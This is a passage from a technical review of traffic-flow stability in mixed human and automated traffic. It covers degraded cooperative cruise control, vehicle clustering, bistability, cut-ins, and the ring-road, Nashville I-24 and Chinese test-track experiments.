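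At a high speed of 25 m/s, the same cars produce neither a threshold nor a valley. Human drivers have an index of about 11 at this speed, so S falls continuously as adoption rises, reaching 0.16 at full adoption. Traffic stays stable throughout, but it damps slow waves less as adoption rises.

Simulations by Han and colleagues fit the mechanism. In a line of 40 cars, 70% of them automated, the leader slowed from 20 to 17 m/s. Cars at the back dropped to 15.8 m/s when the simulation included degradation, but settled smoothly when every automated car kept its data. Nothing else differed between the runs, so the comparison isolates the effect of degradation. In a second simulation, with half the cars automated, a wave grew when traffic moved at 18 m/s and faded at 25 m/s, but human traffic alone would also be unstable at 18 m/s.

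The exact thresholds are uncertain because Han and colleagues report mixtures that pass their full test but fail its low-frequency limit. That is impossible, since the full test includes low frequencies. With the published parameters, the index alone requires about 94% without degradation and about 97% with it, so the penalty may be closer to three percentage points than nine. The ranking is still reliable, and it held in all 100 trials in which they varied the human parameters by up to 10%.

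Variety among the human drivers affected the middle of adoption more than the end. When Han and colleagues replaced their single human model with an equal mix of three, the threshold stayed near 96%, but the speed below which traffic was unstable at p = 0.4 rose from 18 to about 23 m/s. (The 18 is itself hard to square with the figure of 21 m/s for the same region.)

Real driving data support only the human part of the model. Han and colleagues replayed 266 braking events recorded on the US 101 motorway in California, and the simulated drivers' speeds matched those of the real drivers with a median error of 0.85 m/s. The recordings contain no labelled CACC cars, so the map of speed against penetration rate remains a prediction.

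### When automated cars travel together

Degradation depends on automated cars following human drivers, which is common when cars are placed at random. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) describes other arrangements with a clustering intensity, O, which is 0 for random placement, positive when cars of the same kind tend to cluster, and negative when the two kinds tend to alternate. If p is the share of cars that are automated, the chance that the car behind an automated car is also automated is p + O(1 − p), and the share of all cars that are automated and follow a human is (1 − O)p(1 − p).

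In the worked example, clustering has the same effect as replacing A with OC + (1 − O)A. The unstable range shrinks as O rises, but it disappears only when O exceeds about 0.82. With equal numbers of automated and human-driven cars, that requires runs averaging about 11 automated cars, compared with 2 under random placement.

Clustering helps here only because CACC cars damp waves among themselves. Lyu and colleagues studied automated cars that do not cooperate, fitting the intelligent driver model to more than 10 million four-second stretches of recorded driving, separately for each of the four combinations of human or automated follower and leader. They then simulated lines of 100 vehicles. In the mixtures that amplified disturbances most, 5% of simulations at 10 m/s enlarged a disturbance by a factor of more than about 3.5. This 95th-percentile factor fell to about 1.4 at 20 m/s and stayed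 below about 1.05 at 30 m/s. The largest values came with high adoption and strong clustering, not with equal numbers of automated and human-driven cars. Whether automated cars damp or amplify disturbances, the effect accumulates along a cluster of them.

These cars score no better on the index behind a machine than behind a human, so C offers no recovery and fragility tends to rise with adoption. Tests of ACC systems on sale give similar results. However, Lyu and colleagues note that much of the high-speed data for automated cars comes from motorways, so some of the apparent difference between human and automated followers may be due to the roads.

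A degraded mode can also be better than a human driver, and clustering the automated cars then does harm. *Impact of the spatial distribution of CAVs on stochastic traffic oscillations* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates 15 cars on a ring in 10,922 arrangements. The simulated human drivers make random errors, which start waves without any outside disturbance. The degraded cars follow a smoother rule and absorb part of each error. Spreading the automated cars out puts more of them directly behind humans, where they help most. At 60% adoption, the variation in speed, relative to average speed, was 0.158 in the steadiest arrangement and 0.388 in the least steady, and more clustered arrangements tended to be less stable.

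This model meets the opposite condition, with A above H, and its average instability falls as adoption rises. However, a few arrangements at 20%, 40% and 60% adoption were less stable than all-human traffic. Xu and colleagues suggest that a few badly placed automated cars may disrupt the human drivers around them. Chance is another possible explanation because, as they acknowledge, random errors alone can produce large differences between runs on such a small ring. The clustered arrangements were less steady but had higher average speeds and used less fuel, so a road authority that judged them by speed would pick the less stable layout.

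### Removing the valley

The condition A < H suggests that the most direct remedy is a better degraded mode. Assuming no delays, the ACC car in Han and colleagues' model would stop amplifying waves if its time gap were increased from 1.5 to about 2.7 seconds, or if it responded about seven times as strongly to speed differences. The longer gap would take up more road space. The stronger response would avoid this, but it relies on accurate and prompt measurements of the leader's speed.

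A car can also reconstruct the missing data. *Soft Degradation of CAVs Based on Historical Dynamic Information* (2023) proposes that a car without a radio link should estimate its leader's acceleration from its own recent sensor readings and continue cooperative control. In both theory and simulation, this made traffic more stable than existing fallback strategies. Past readings don't show what a driver is about to do, so the method presumably works best when the leader's speed changes gradually.

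Human-driven cars could also carry radios. *Stability and capacity for heterogeneous traffic flow mixed with vehicles* examines this as a way to keep the CACC cars behind them from degrading, and *String Stability Analysis of Mixed CACC Vehicular Flow With Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication* (Qin and Li, 2020) analyses stability when manually driven vehicles have radios. If a fraction r of human-driven cars have radios, and CACC works as well behind them as behind automated cars, the worked example changes as it did under clustering, with r in place of O. More than four in five human-driven cars would therefore need radios before the unstable stretch disappeared, and most of it would remain if only half had them.

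That may be hard to achieve, because drivers would be paying for a radio that makes someone else's car work better. Guo, Orosz and Molnar (2023), in *Connected Cruise and Traffic Control for Pairs of Connected Automated Vehicles*, point out that owners of human-driven cars may decline to buy one, whereas adding a radio to a car that is already automated costs relatively little. They therefore link automated cars in pairs, with human drivers between them. The rear car responds to the speed of the front car several places ahead, and the front car responds to the rear one.

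Guo and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated lines of 100 cars whose human drivers all amplified waves, with 20 random arrangements at each level of adoption. Automated cars formed pairs with one to seven human drivers between them. With radio links, 10% adoption was enough to make the last car's speed vary less than the first car's, while without them it took about 30%. Speed fluctuations were smaller with 20% linked cars than with 100% unlinked ACC cars. Because the ACC in this model damps waves, unlike the ACC of Han and colleagues, the result doesn't show how much links would help cars whose fallback ACC performs poorly.

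Data from more vehicles also lowers the adoption rate needed for stability when automated cars do follow one another. *Information Flow Topology in Mixed Traffic* (2023) compares plain CACC with designs that use data from several vehicles ahead or several behind. With groups of at most four cars, stability required 50% adoption under plain CACC, 40% with data from vehicles ahead, and 30% with data from vehicles behind. With groups of up to six or eight, the designs using data from behind required only 20%. These rates are all far below the 96% of Han and colleagues.

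Except for some of the simulations, all of these calculations concern small disturbances. Guo and colleagues noticed in their simulations that the same line of cars could dampen a disturbance after some movements of the lead car and amplify it after others. They called this bistability and left it for later work. An index that depends only on the cars' responses near the steady state cannot detect it.

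## What changes with hard braking, lane changes and merging roads?

Small-disturbance theory usually assumes that everyone stays in one lane, but on real roads people brake hard, change lanes and merge. Lyu and colleagues say their single-lane study leaves out lane changes, merges, bottlenecks and networks. Any of these could make traffic worst at an intermediate level of adoption, and the linear theory would miss it.

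### The same drivers can flow smoothly or jam

Bistability means two stable states exist under the same conditions. Tadaki and colleagues, for example, saw both free and jammed flow at the same density in the Nagoya Dome. Molnar and Orosz (2024), in *Destroying Phantom Jams with Connectivity and Automation*, simulated a line of 49 identical human drivers travelling at 30 m/s. When the lead car briefly slowed by 15 m/s, the disturbance faded. When it slowed by 16 m/s, the same drivers ended up in stop-and-go traffic.

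Their model keeps two features that linear theory drops. Cars cannot brake harder than 7 m/s² or accelerate harder than 3 m/s², and the speed a driver wants follows an S-shaped curve, from zero at a gap of 5 metres to 30 m/s at 55 metres. The response to the gap, α, is proportional to the slope of that curve, so one driver has different coefficients at different speeds. If κ is the slope, the published settings give (α, β, γ) = (0.4κ, 0.9, 0.5), and therefore

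Δ = 0.56 − 0.8κ.

Above about 25 m/s the curve is shallow, Δ is positive and these drivers damp waves. Between about 5 and 25 m/s they amplify slow waves. Light braking at 30 m/s keeps every car above this range, while hard braking brings the following cars into it. That doesn't always cause a jam, since the slowdown of 15 m/s also brought cars into this range and still faded.

The jam is a stable pattern. On a ring of 24 cars, each car's speed keeps swinging between zero and the speed limit. An unstable oscillation of intermediate size lies between this pattern and smooth flow, and it would repeat forever if nothing disturbed it. Roughly, smaller disturbances fade and larger ones grow into the jam, although their shape and frequency also matter. The margin was much smaller in denser traffic. When the cars started closer together, a slowdown of 6 m/s faded but one of 8 m/s caused a jam. Molnar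 and Orosz found bistability across a wide range of driver settings, and also in lines of drivers who differed at random.

They then automated every third car on the ring, and later every second car. Each automated car responded to the car directly ahead and, by radio, to the next automated car further ahead, which gave it early warning of a slowdown. At 33% adoption, some controller settings still left the traffic bistable, but many removed the jammed state. At 50%, more settings were stable, and a smaller proportion of the stable settings were bistable.

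Bistability therefore does not disappear at a single penetration rate. With well-chosen settings it is gone at 33%, but with poor ones it survives at 50%. In simulations with one good pair of settings, 17% was enough to smooth out a braking event, and instability appeared below 15%. Without radios, 33% was not enough, but 50% was. The runs at 17% and 25% are weaker evidence than the rest because Molnar and Orosz searched fully for jammed states only at 33% and 50%.

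These results don't suggest that instability peaks at intermediate levels of adoption, although the analysis covers only evenly spaced automated cars making up at most 50% of traffic. The human drivers in the mixed runs reacted more slowly than those in the all-human example and were unstable even without hard braking. Adding automated cars with poor settings could improve such traffic from unstable to bistable. But bistable traffic can still jam after one hard stop, so the critical penetration rates from linear theory may be too low for roads where people brake hard.

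Radio range is also a limit in the earliest stage of adoption. Current equipment reaches a few hundred metres, but with 50 metres of road per car and 5% adoption, evenly spaced automated cars would be a kilometre apart.

### One automated car for two lanes

On a road with several lanes, an automated car directly controls only the traffic behind it in its own lane. Highway patrol officers hold back traffic in every lane with a "traffic break", in which one car weaves across the whole road. *Hybrid System Stability Analysis of Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Li, Dong and Wu, 2023) examines when an automated car could do the same. Its model has two 400-metre rings side by side, each with 19 human drivers, and one automated car that switches between them at fixed intervals. The unevenness of the traffic is measured as the variance of the spacings plus the variance of the speeds.

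| Time in each lane | Result | Unevenness added when the car leaves a lane |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | Both lanes calm | 1.5 |
| 8.5 s | Waves in both lanes | 53.5 |
| 30 s | Both lanes calm | 19.3 |
| 120 s | Waves in the lane without the automated car | 18.9 |

The pattern comes from three effects. While the automated car is in a lane, unevenness there usually falls. After it leaves, unevenness dips for about 3.5 seconds as drivers close the gap it left, then grows by about 3.4% per second until it returns. The third effect comes from the lane change itself. When the car leaves, the spacings ahead of it and behind it, a and b, merge into one of a + b. Since (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab, leaving increases unevenness most when both spacings are large. In a perfectly even lane of 20 cars spaced 20 metres apart, the departure creates one spacing of 40 metres, and the variance of the spacings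 jumps from 0 to about 20, close to the simulated figure for the 30-second interval.

After entering a lane, the automated car first lets its gap widen to absorb the wave, then closes it later. When it changes lanes every 8.5 seconds, it leaves before closing the gap, which explains the large jump. When it changes every 3 seconds, it returns before the traffic has changed much, so its exits and entries nearly cancel and it acts almost as if it were in both lanes at once. When it changes every 120 seconds, it is away from each lane for too long. By Li, Dong and Wu's fitted growth rates, unevenness in the lane it has left grows about 2.4-fold in 30 seconds and nearly fifty-fold in 120. The car disrupts traffic less if it closes its gap before leaving, waits for a large space in the other lane and matches the speed there.

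The automated share is one car in 39, or 2.6%, in every row of the table. The result therefore shows that the same share can calm traffic or disturb it, but not how stability changes with p. It also depends on generous assumptions. The automated car switches lanes instantly and knows the position and speed of every car in its lane, and the human drivers never change lanes, though on a real road some would be tempted to move into a 40-metre gap.

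### When people cut in

Badly judged lane changes by human drivers leave gaps that can set off traffic waves, or even a breakdown near a bottleneck (*When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, 2026). People may also change lanes more aggressively around automated cars. In *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, Song (2026) models drivers who know that an automated car will always brake to let them in and who expect a human driver not to give way. The simulated driver accepts a gap of 12 metres in front of an automated car but requires about 23 metres in front of a human.

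A human driver can exploit an automated car by cutting in. This takes one of each, so Song makes the resulting friction proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of cars that are automated. When half the cars are automated, the density of cars in a 500-metre weaving section, where traffic streams cross, rises by 18% even though the inflow stays constant. In heavier traffic, the queue reaches the start of the simulated road after about 400 seconds, compared with 600 without cut-ins. Capacity is lowest at about 45% adoption.

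Cut-ins do peak at partial adoption, but the position of the peak depends on which cut-ins the model includes. The simulated friction term includes only those in front of automated cars. By the paper's estimates, people would also cut in on one another when the gap is between 23 metres and the 30 metres needed for an ordinary lane change. Adding those cases, at 30 cars per kilometre and using Song's formula for the distribution of gaps, moves the peak from 50% adoption to about 27%. The peak is then only 16% above the all-human level.

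Song describes the effect as instability, but in this type of model speed adjusts at once to density, so small disturbances cannot grow into stop-and-go waves. The calculation instead shows a bottleneck whose capacity falls in the middle of adoption, so congestion starts sooner. Song assumes that each cut-in disturbs traffic for 20 seconds, which reduces capacity by about 7% at an even mix. If the disturbance lasts 5 seconds, the loss is about 1%. Song has not yet calibrated the model against recorded cut-ins.

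*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) found no such peak in a related measure, the rate of rear-end conflicts (near misses). In its driving-simulator experiment, 63 people completed 241 drives among varying shares of automated trucks. The estimated rate stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 conflicts per 100 km whatever the share. It varied more between road layouts, from 1.5 to 4.9. This is only weak evidence against Song's mechanism, because near misses are not waves and people may drive more cautiously around trucks than around cars.

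### Two rings that exchange traffic

Merging can make a network unstable even if no wave passes from car to car. Gu and Saberi (2019), in *Network traffic instability in a two-ring system*, studied two identical single-lane rings joined by short links. Whenever a car reaches an exit, it moves to the other ring with a fixed probability s. If q(k) is the flow at density k and l is the length of each ring, the density of the first ring changes at the rate

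(s / l) × (q(k₂) − q(k₁)).

Flow rises with density up to a critical value and then falls. Below that value, the fuller of the two rings has the higher flow, so it sends out more cars than it receives and the rings even out. Above it, the fuller ring moves so slowly that it sends out fewer cars than it receives. Any small difference then grows until one ring is congested and the other flows freely. In the extreme case, one ring is full and the other empty, and the whole network stops at half its maximum density. The flow of automated traffic also eventually falls as density rises, so automation can delay this split but not prevent it.

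Gu and Saberi then simulated the cars individually, with half of them switching rings at each exit. Automated cars that followed closely and did not cooperate at the merges made traffic worse. The network split well before the critical density predicted for such cars, and the maximum flow sometimes fell below 1,000 vehicles an hour. Cooperative cars doubled their time gap within 30 metres of a merge if they detected a vehicle with a radio on the other approach. They kept the maximum flow near 2,000 vehicles an hour.

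Cooperative cars were mixed with human-driven cars in steps of 25%. When the human-driven cars had no radios, the density at which traffic on the rings became uneven hardly changed up to 50% adoption and was visibly higher only from 75%. When the human-driven cars had radios, 25% adoption still didn't raise that density, but 50% and 75% did. Radios in the human-driven cars made a difference only at 50% adoption.

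This may be because radios in human-driven cars let them cooperate with automated cars, and such pairs are most common when half the cars are automated. Here extra equipment helps most midway through adoption, and cooperative cars did not make the network split earlier at any level of adoption than it did with humans alone.

Gu and Saberi nevertheless warn against reading the later split as a gain in stability. They prefer to divide the density at which the rings become uneven (the splitting density) by the jam density, at which traffic stands still. In their model, automated cars stop half a metre apart and human drivers two metres apart. For cars five metres long, the jam density therefore rises from about 143 cars per kilometre with no adoption to 182 with full adoption. The splitting density would have to rise by 27% to keep the ratio the same. More adoption may well make the network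 more stable, but we can't tell from the simulated splitting densities alone.

In the city grid simulated in *MIXSim* (2026), total travel time falls clearly as the automated share rises from 0 to 100%, but most of the improvement comes from the model's assumption that automated cars keep shorter time gaps.

Control systems may cause further problems at intermediate levels of adoption, because some rely on an estimate of the share of cars that are automated. *Dynamic Speed Limit Control of Connected Automated Vehicles in Freeway Networks* (2026) simulates a motorway on which congestion from a lost lane spreads back to a merge. A controller slows the automated cars upstream to protect the bottleneck. When it relied on a nominal estimate of the automated share, the bottleneck spent 118 minutes in breakdown, close to the result with no control. A controller that allowed for uncertainty in the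 share cut this to 84 minutes. If automated cars arrive at random, the local share varies most when the overall share, p, is 0.5. Among 20 passing cars, its standard deviation is about 11 percentage points at p = 0.5 and 7 at p = 0.1. A controller that relies on the average share would then make its largest errors near an even mix, even if drivers were no less stable there.

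## What have experiments with real cars shown?

Most experiments with mixed traffic have put one automated car, or a very small share of automated cars, among human drivers, so they test the earliest stage of adoption. The exception is a Chinese experiment with shorter and longer lines of cars, in which between about a third and two thirds of the cars were automated.

### One controlled car on a ring

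Stern and colleagues repeated Sugiyama's experiment on a 260-metre track with 21 or 22 cars, one of which could control its own speed while a trained driver steered. That car made up 4.5% to 4.8% of the traffic. The team told the other drivers to follow as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth the traffic themselves. In each run, the team let a wave form and persist for at least 45 seconds before starting to control the one car.

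The first controller, FollowerStopper, needs a target speed, which an outside observer chose. The car drives at that speed whenever the gap to the car ahead is safe. If the car is not closing in, a gap of 6 metres is enough. Between 6 and 5.25 metres, the controller blends the target speed with the speed of the car ahead. Below 5.25 metres it commands a speed lower than that of the car ahead, and at 4.5 metres it commands a stop. These distances grow when the car is closing in. At a closing speed of 3 m/s, the controller starts to adjust the car's speed at 15 metres and commands a stop at 7.5 metres.

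A car that holds a constant speed does not respond to its leader. In the linear theory α and γ are then zero, so the gain is zero and the wave ends at that car. The gap between the two cars widens when the leader speeds up and narrows when it slows. If the leader's speed swings by 2 m/s either side of the average every 30 seconds, the gap has to grow and shrink by about 19 metres. The controlled car loses no time overall if its target speed equals the average speed of the traffic. If the target is too high, the car uses up its gap and has to brake like the others, and if it is too low, the car holds up the traffic behind it.

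The first run, with 21 cars, tested several targets in turn.

| Phase | Spread of speeds (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Throughput (cars per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, no control | 3.31 | 24.6 | 1,827 |
| Target 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 18.0 | 1,780 |
| Target 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 15.0 | 1,915 |
| Target 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 14.1 | 2,085 |
| Target 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 17.7 | 1,952 |
| Target 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 | 16.7 | 1,938 |
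| Control switched off | 1.44 | 17.4 | 2,133 |

At the best setting, the standard deviation of the cars' speeds was 81% lower than during the wave, fuel use was 42.5% lower and throughput was 14% higher. Hard braking almost disappeared. Raising the controlled car's target speed to 8.0 m/s brought back a wave and reduced the average speed of all the cars from about 7.2 to 6.7 m/s.

In the second run, a trained human driver did the same job using the speedometer, aiming first for 14 and then 16 miles per hour. The spread of speeds fell by 50%, fuel use fell by 22%, and throughput rose by 10%. The calming effect therefore comes from how the car is driven, and a person can drive that way too.

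The third run, with 22 cars, used a controller that needs no outside observer. Its target is the car's own average speed over the last 38 seconds, about one lap. When the gap to the car ahead exceeds 7 metres, it adds up to 1 m/s to catch up, and when the gap is short, it follows that car's speed. The spread of speeds fell by 55% and fuel use by 28%, but throughput also fell by 2.5%. The controller also damped a second wave that formed while it was active.

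The evidence on fuel is stronger than the evidence on throughput. All three runs used less fuel under control, but throughput in the first run peaked after the team had switched control off, while the wave was still re-forming. The percentages also compare the first interval with a wave to the best interval with control, which favours the controllers. The team tested each method in only one run of seven to ten minutes, at roughly 25 km/h. The best evidence that control suppressed the waves is that they came back in the first two runs once control stopped. The third run ended with the controller still on, so it lacks this check.

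### Does a ring flatter the controlled car?

On a ring, the controlled car follows the same cars it has just calmed, so any disturbance it absorbs also disappears from the traffic ahead of it. On an open road, the calmer traffic stays behind the car, and new disturbances keep arriving from the front. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (Molnár, Hopka and colleagues, 2022) proposes recreating the loop by radio. An automated car would receive data from a human-driven car some way behind it and adjust its own speed to calm the traffic in between. In simulation, a line of traffic with one such car slowed down less after its leader braked than a line with many automated cars that responded only to the car ahead.

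*Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* points out that a ring corresponds to an endless straight road on which the same traffic repeats, so one controlled car among 22 on a ring represents a road where every 22nd car is controlled. But a small ring is too short to contain the longest waves, so traffic on a 22-car ring can be stable when traffic on a long road with the same share of controlled cars is not.

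Giammarino, Baldi and colleagues (2021), in *Traffic Flow on a Ring with a Single Autonomous Vehicle*, distinguish two properties that the ring experiment could not separate. Traffic is stable if every disturbance eventually dies out, but a disturbance in stable traffic can still grow from car to car first. They call a ring of a given size weakly ring stable if it is stable and the worst-case response does not increase from any car to the one behind.

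Giammarino and colleagues' model of a ring with 21 human drivers and one automated car is stable but not weakly ring stable. A one-second push on the automated car caused a disturbance that grew as it passed back through the line, then faded. When the simulated human drivers made continual small errors, fluctuations kept appearing and dying away. Stern and colleagues' speed records look similar during the controlled part of the first run, with smaller, irregular variations but no lasting stop-and-go wave. Giammarino and colleagues could achieve both kinds of stability only on rings of up to four cars, which means that at least 25% of cars would have to be automated. They leave open whether a better controller could achieve both with a smaller share of automated cars.

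The linear formula helps explain the difference. Giammarino and colleagues analysed a version of the averaging controller that replaces the 38-second average with the mean of the car's and its leader's current speeds, so it is not quite the controller used on the track. In this version, the car responds to its own speed as strongly as to its leader's. Then β equals γ, and Δ is −2α, so the car itself amplifies slow swings. Their redesign adds a pull towards a fixed target speed, which raises β without raising γ and makes damping possible.

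To stabilise a ring of 22 cars, however, the redesigned car must barely respond to the car ahead. With the chosen setting, the linear formula implies that it would take more than an hour to correct most of an error in its gap. If one car in four is automated, each can respond much more strongly, and the time falls to about 15 seconds. One car in 22 can therefore remove a wave on a ring, but this design would be unlikely to do so on a real road, where other drivers would fill the gap.

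*Impact of Disturbances on Mixed Traffic Control with Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proves that some disturbances to the cars' speeds can still destabilise a ring with one automated car. It lists gusts of wind and the randomness of human drivers as possible sources.

### A hundred cars on a motorway

A consortium called CIRCLES tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, which carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day and has stop-and-go traffic in most rush hours. According to Piccoli, a team of more than 60 researchers sent out 100 partly automated cars on five mornings in the week of 14 November 2022 and tried several controllers, some based on mathematical models and others on AI. A system of 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the road recorded the path of every vehicle, so the researchers could study the surrounding traffic as well as their own cars.

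*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a control system with two layers. A central speed planner combined live traffic data from outside suppliers and the 100 cars, and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. Software in the car then overrode the manufacturer's cruise control, using the car's existing sensors. Some models accepted direct commands for acceleration or torque, while others let the software change only the cruise control's settings. A car in a motorway queue cannot easily tell what average speed the traffic ahead will have. The speed planner solves this problem, which the ring experiment left to an outside observer. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a different kind of controller for the same road. It learned by trial and error from recorded traffic and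 also used information about conditions further ahead.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest measurement, which follows one of the 100 cars, a Toyota RAV4, through one wave in the third of four lanes on the morning of 16 November. The car's controller calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. The first kept the car able to stop safely even if the car ahead braked as hard as possible, the second moved it towards its target speed, and the third anticipated the movements of the car ahead to brake as gently as possible. Without data from the speed planner, the controller could estimate the target speed from the average speed of the car ahead over roughly one wave.

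Hayat and colleagues compared traffic up to 1,400 metres ahead of the car, which the car could not have influenced, with traffic up to 400 metres behind it. The variance of speeds was 19.6 m²/s² ahead and 9.4 m²/s² behind, a reduction of 52%. The ring experiment reported standard deviations instead. Measured that way, the reduction here is 31%, compared with 50% to 81% on the ring. In the leftmost lane, which had no automated car, the wave passed through the same stretch of road unchecked.

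The effect faded with distance.

| Traffic included behind the car | Variance of speeds compared with traffic ahead |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 400 m | −52% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 800 m | −41% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,200 m | −11% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

Waves reappeared about 600 metres back. Since each row of the table includes all the traffic nearer to the car, the traffic more than about 800 metres back must have been rougher than the traffic ahead. The table contradicts the halving over 1.4 km behind the car reported in the paper's introduction. The ring objection predicts this pattern, because on an open road human drivers further back can restart the wave and the smoothed traffic does not circle back to the front of the controlled car.

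The range of the effect gives a rough idea of how many such cars a road would need. If cars in dense traffic are about 20 metres apart, the 600-metre calm stretch contains about 30 cars. If automated cars were evenly spread and made up 3% of the cars in a lane, there would be one roughly every 670 metres, and the calm stretches would nearly meet. At 1%, there would be one every 2 km, and the calm stretches would cover less than a third of the lane. The planners expected the 100 cars to make up between 1% and 3% of the traffic.

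These results come from a single wave. Comparing the front and back groups of cars also assumes that their speeds would otherwise have been equally uneven, although the groups met the wave at different times and places. The software also didn't drive the whole time. The controller could switch off when another car cut in closely, and it could be turned on only above 20 miles per hour. In slow traffic the driver sometimes had to follow its commands by hand, while a researcher in the passenger seat monitored them. The front sensor also lost track of the car ahead several times. If the software then underestimated the speed of the traffic, the car could fall so far behind that the sensor never detected the car ahead again. The team therefore made the software gradually increase its estimate of the gap until the car sped up.

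The combined effect of the 100 cars is much harder to measure, because nobody can rerun the same rush hour without them and traffic differs from one morning to the next. Smoother traffic on one of the five mornings would therefore not by itself be evidence that the cars caused it. The cars made up 1% to 3% of traffic and used several controllers in one week, so a modest improvement could easily be lost in ordinary variation.

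Simulation avoids this problem, but its results depend on the model. In *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium*, Ameli, Mcquade and colleagues (2024) fitted a simulation to data from six miles of the road, then added 100 automated cars in several scenarios. They used the results to check the routes before the test. The main journal papers followed in February 2025. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* offers a roadmap for large experiments in live traffic, lessons from this one and an introduction to the companion papers. One of those, *Traffic Smoothing Using Explicit Local Controllers*, is the final version of the single-car study and reaches the same conclusion as the preprint.

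*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses data from the cameras, covering nine weeks of weekday rush hours from May to July 2024, to generate more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories. It estimates how far emissions could fall if the waves were smoothed, but doesn't measure how far the 100 cars smoothed them in 2022. The data also show how much ordinary mornings differ, and a future test could use a record like this as its baseline.

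### Six automated cars in longer and longer lines

The ring and motorway experiments both tested shares of automated cars below 5%. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports tests at higher shares, with the same six automated cars placed in lines of 7, 10, 13 and 20 vehicles. Behind the leading car, they made up 100%, 67%, 50% and 32% of the vehicles, respectively. The tests took place in October 2021 on a straight test track about 1.5 km long. The leading car used cruise control to hold a constant 20 or 30 km/h, so every fluctuation had to start among the cars behind it. For an all-human comparison, the team also ran the three longer lines with the drivers of the automated cars controlling the speed themselves.

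In the table, fluctuation means the standard deviation over time of the line's average speed. Each cell gives the result at 20 km/h, then at 30 km/h. The change in flow follows from the length of the line, since at a given speed a longer line means fewer cars per hour.

| Automated share | Human followers | Fluctuation, all-human line (km/h) | Fluctuation, mixed line (km/h) | Flow compared with all-human line |
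|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | – | 0.19 / 0.22 | – |
| 67% | 3 | 1.62 / 1.80 | 0.42 / 0.56 | −23% / −21% |
| 50% | 6 | 1.09 / 1.49 | 1.04 / 1.12 | −20% / −23% |
| 32% | 13 | 1.12 / 2.31 | 1.10 / 1.12 | −13% / −16% |

At a share of 67%, the automated cars cut the fluctuation by more than two thirds, and speed differences grew much more slowly from car to car. At 50% and 32%, Zheng and colleagues found no significant effect on that growth. The longest line at 30 km/h may be an exception. Its average speed fluctuated only half as much as in the all-human runs, but there were only two all-human runs to compare it with.

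Flow, however, fell as the share of automated cars rose. At 20 km/h, the mixed lines carried about 1,460 cars per hour at a share of 32%, 1,410 at 50% and 1,350 at 67%. The automated cars kept a time gap of 1.5 seconds plus a fixed distance, so they took up more road than the human-driven cars. With equal numbers of the two kinds, the line lost at least a fifth of its flow and gained almost nothing in stability.

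These results show no sign of a peak in instability, since the fluctuation was not clearly worse in any of the three mixed lines than in the all-human line. This agrees with the theory for cars with fixed behaviour, which applies here because the automated cars followed the same rule whatever was in front of them. For the same reason, the experiment did not test degraded CACC, the mechanism most likely to produce a peak.

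The automated cars were not especially good at damping waves either. Their settings correspond to (α, β, γ) = (0.3, 0.75, 0.3), which gives Δ = −0.13. By the linear formula, each car enlarges slow swings by up to 2%, or by about 7% with the lag of roughly half a second that Zheng and colleagues measured in most of the cars. The automated cars probably calmed the line of ten mainly because they started fewer disturbances than the people they replaced. Human drivers keep changing how closely they want to follow, and the team's simulation matched the recordings when each driver's preferred time gap varied over time between 0.3 and 1.55 seconds.

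If so, the number of human drivers may matter as well as the share of automated cars. The experiment cannot separate their effects, because the lines with lower shares were also longer and had more human drivers. A line of 20 with 13 automated cars would have been a useful comparison, but the team had only six automated cars.

Better settings might also remove the trade-off between stability and flow. In simulations of the longest line, disturbances grew fastest when the response to the gap was about 0.25, close to the 0.3 that the team had used on the track. In the linear formula, Δ is lowest at almost the same value, 0.24. Raising the response to speed differences from 0.3 to 1.0 made the simulated line steadier and also slightly shorter, at 247 metres instead of 252. Raising the time gap from 1.4 to 2.6 seconds made the line steadier too, but lengthened it from 251 to 282 metres. The lack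 of benefit at an even mix may therefore be due more to the settings used on the track than to the mix.

### Putting people back into the experiment

Drivers in the track experiments had little freedom. On the ring they were told to close gaps, and on the Chinese track they could not change lanes. On a real road, drivers may overtake a car that leaves a large gap or move into the gap, or they may learn to drive more smoothly.

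Benjamin Seibold of Temple University, who took part in both the ring experiment and the Nashville test, is now working with a team at the Fraunhofer ITWM research institute in Germany. They are using a driving simulator called RODOS to study how human behaviour interacts with automation and traffic flow, according to idw's *Forschen gegen den Phantomstau* (September 2026). They want to know how assistance systems, automated vehicles and drivers themselves can prevent jams that have no visible cause.

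In a driving simulator, researchers can test many people in exactly the same traffic, with and without an automated car that smooths the flow, which no motorway test can do. But the other vehicles are models, so simulators are more reliable for measuring how one person responds to an automated car than for measuring how a wave would grow through a long line of human drivers.

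## How do the automated vehicles now on the road, and the people around them, behave?

The controlled cars in the ring and motorway experiments ran software written to calm traffic. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) concludes that carmakers instead tune adaptive cruise control (ACC) for comfort and smooth driving, which makes it slow to respond. As a result, the systems on sale are not string stable, meaning that a disturbance grows as it passes back from car to car.

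Early simulations had suggested the opposite. In one that Korbmacher and colleagues describe, giving a particular kind of adaptive cruise control (ACC) to 20% of cars removed congestion almost completely. The simulated cars responded better than the ACC cars that were later sold.

### Cruise control that amplifies waves

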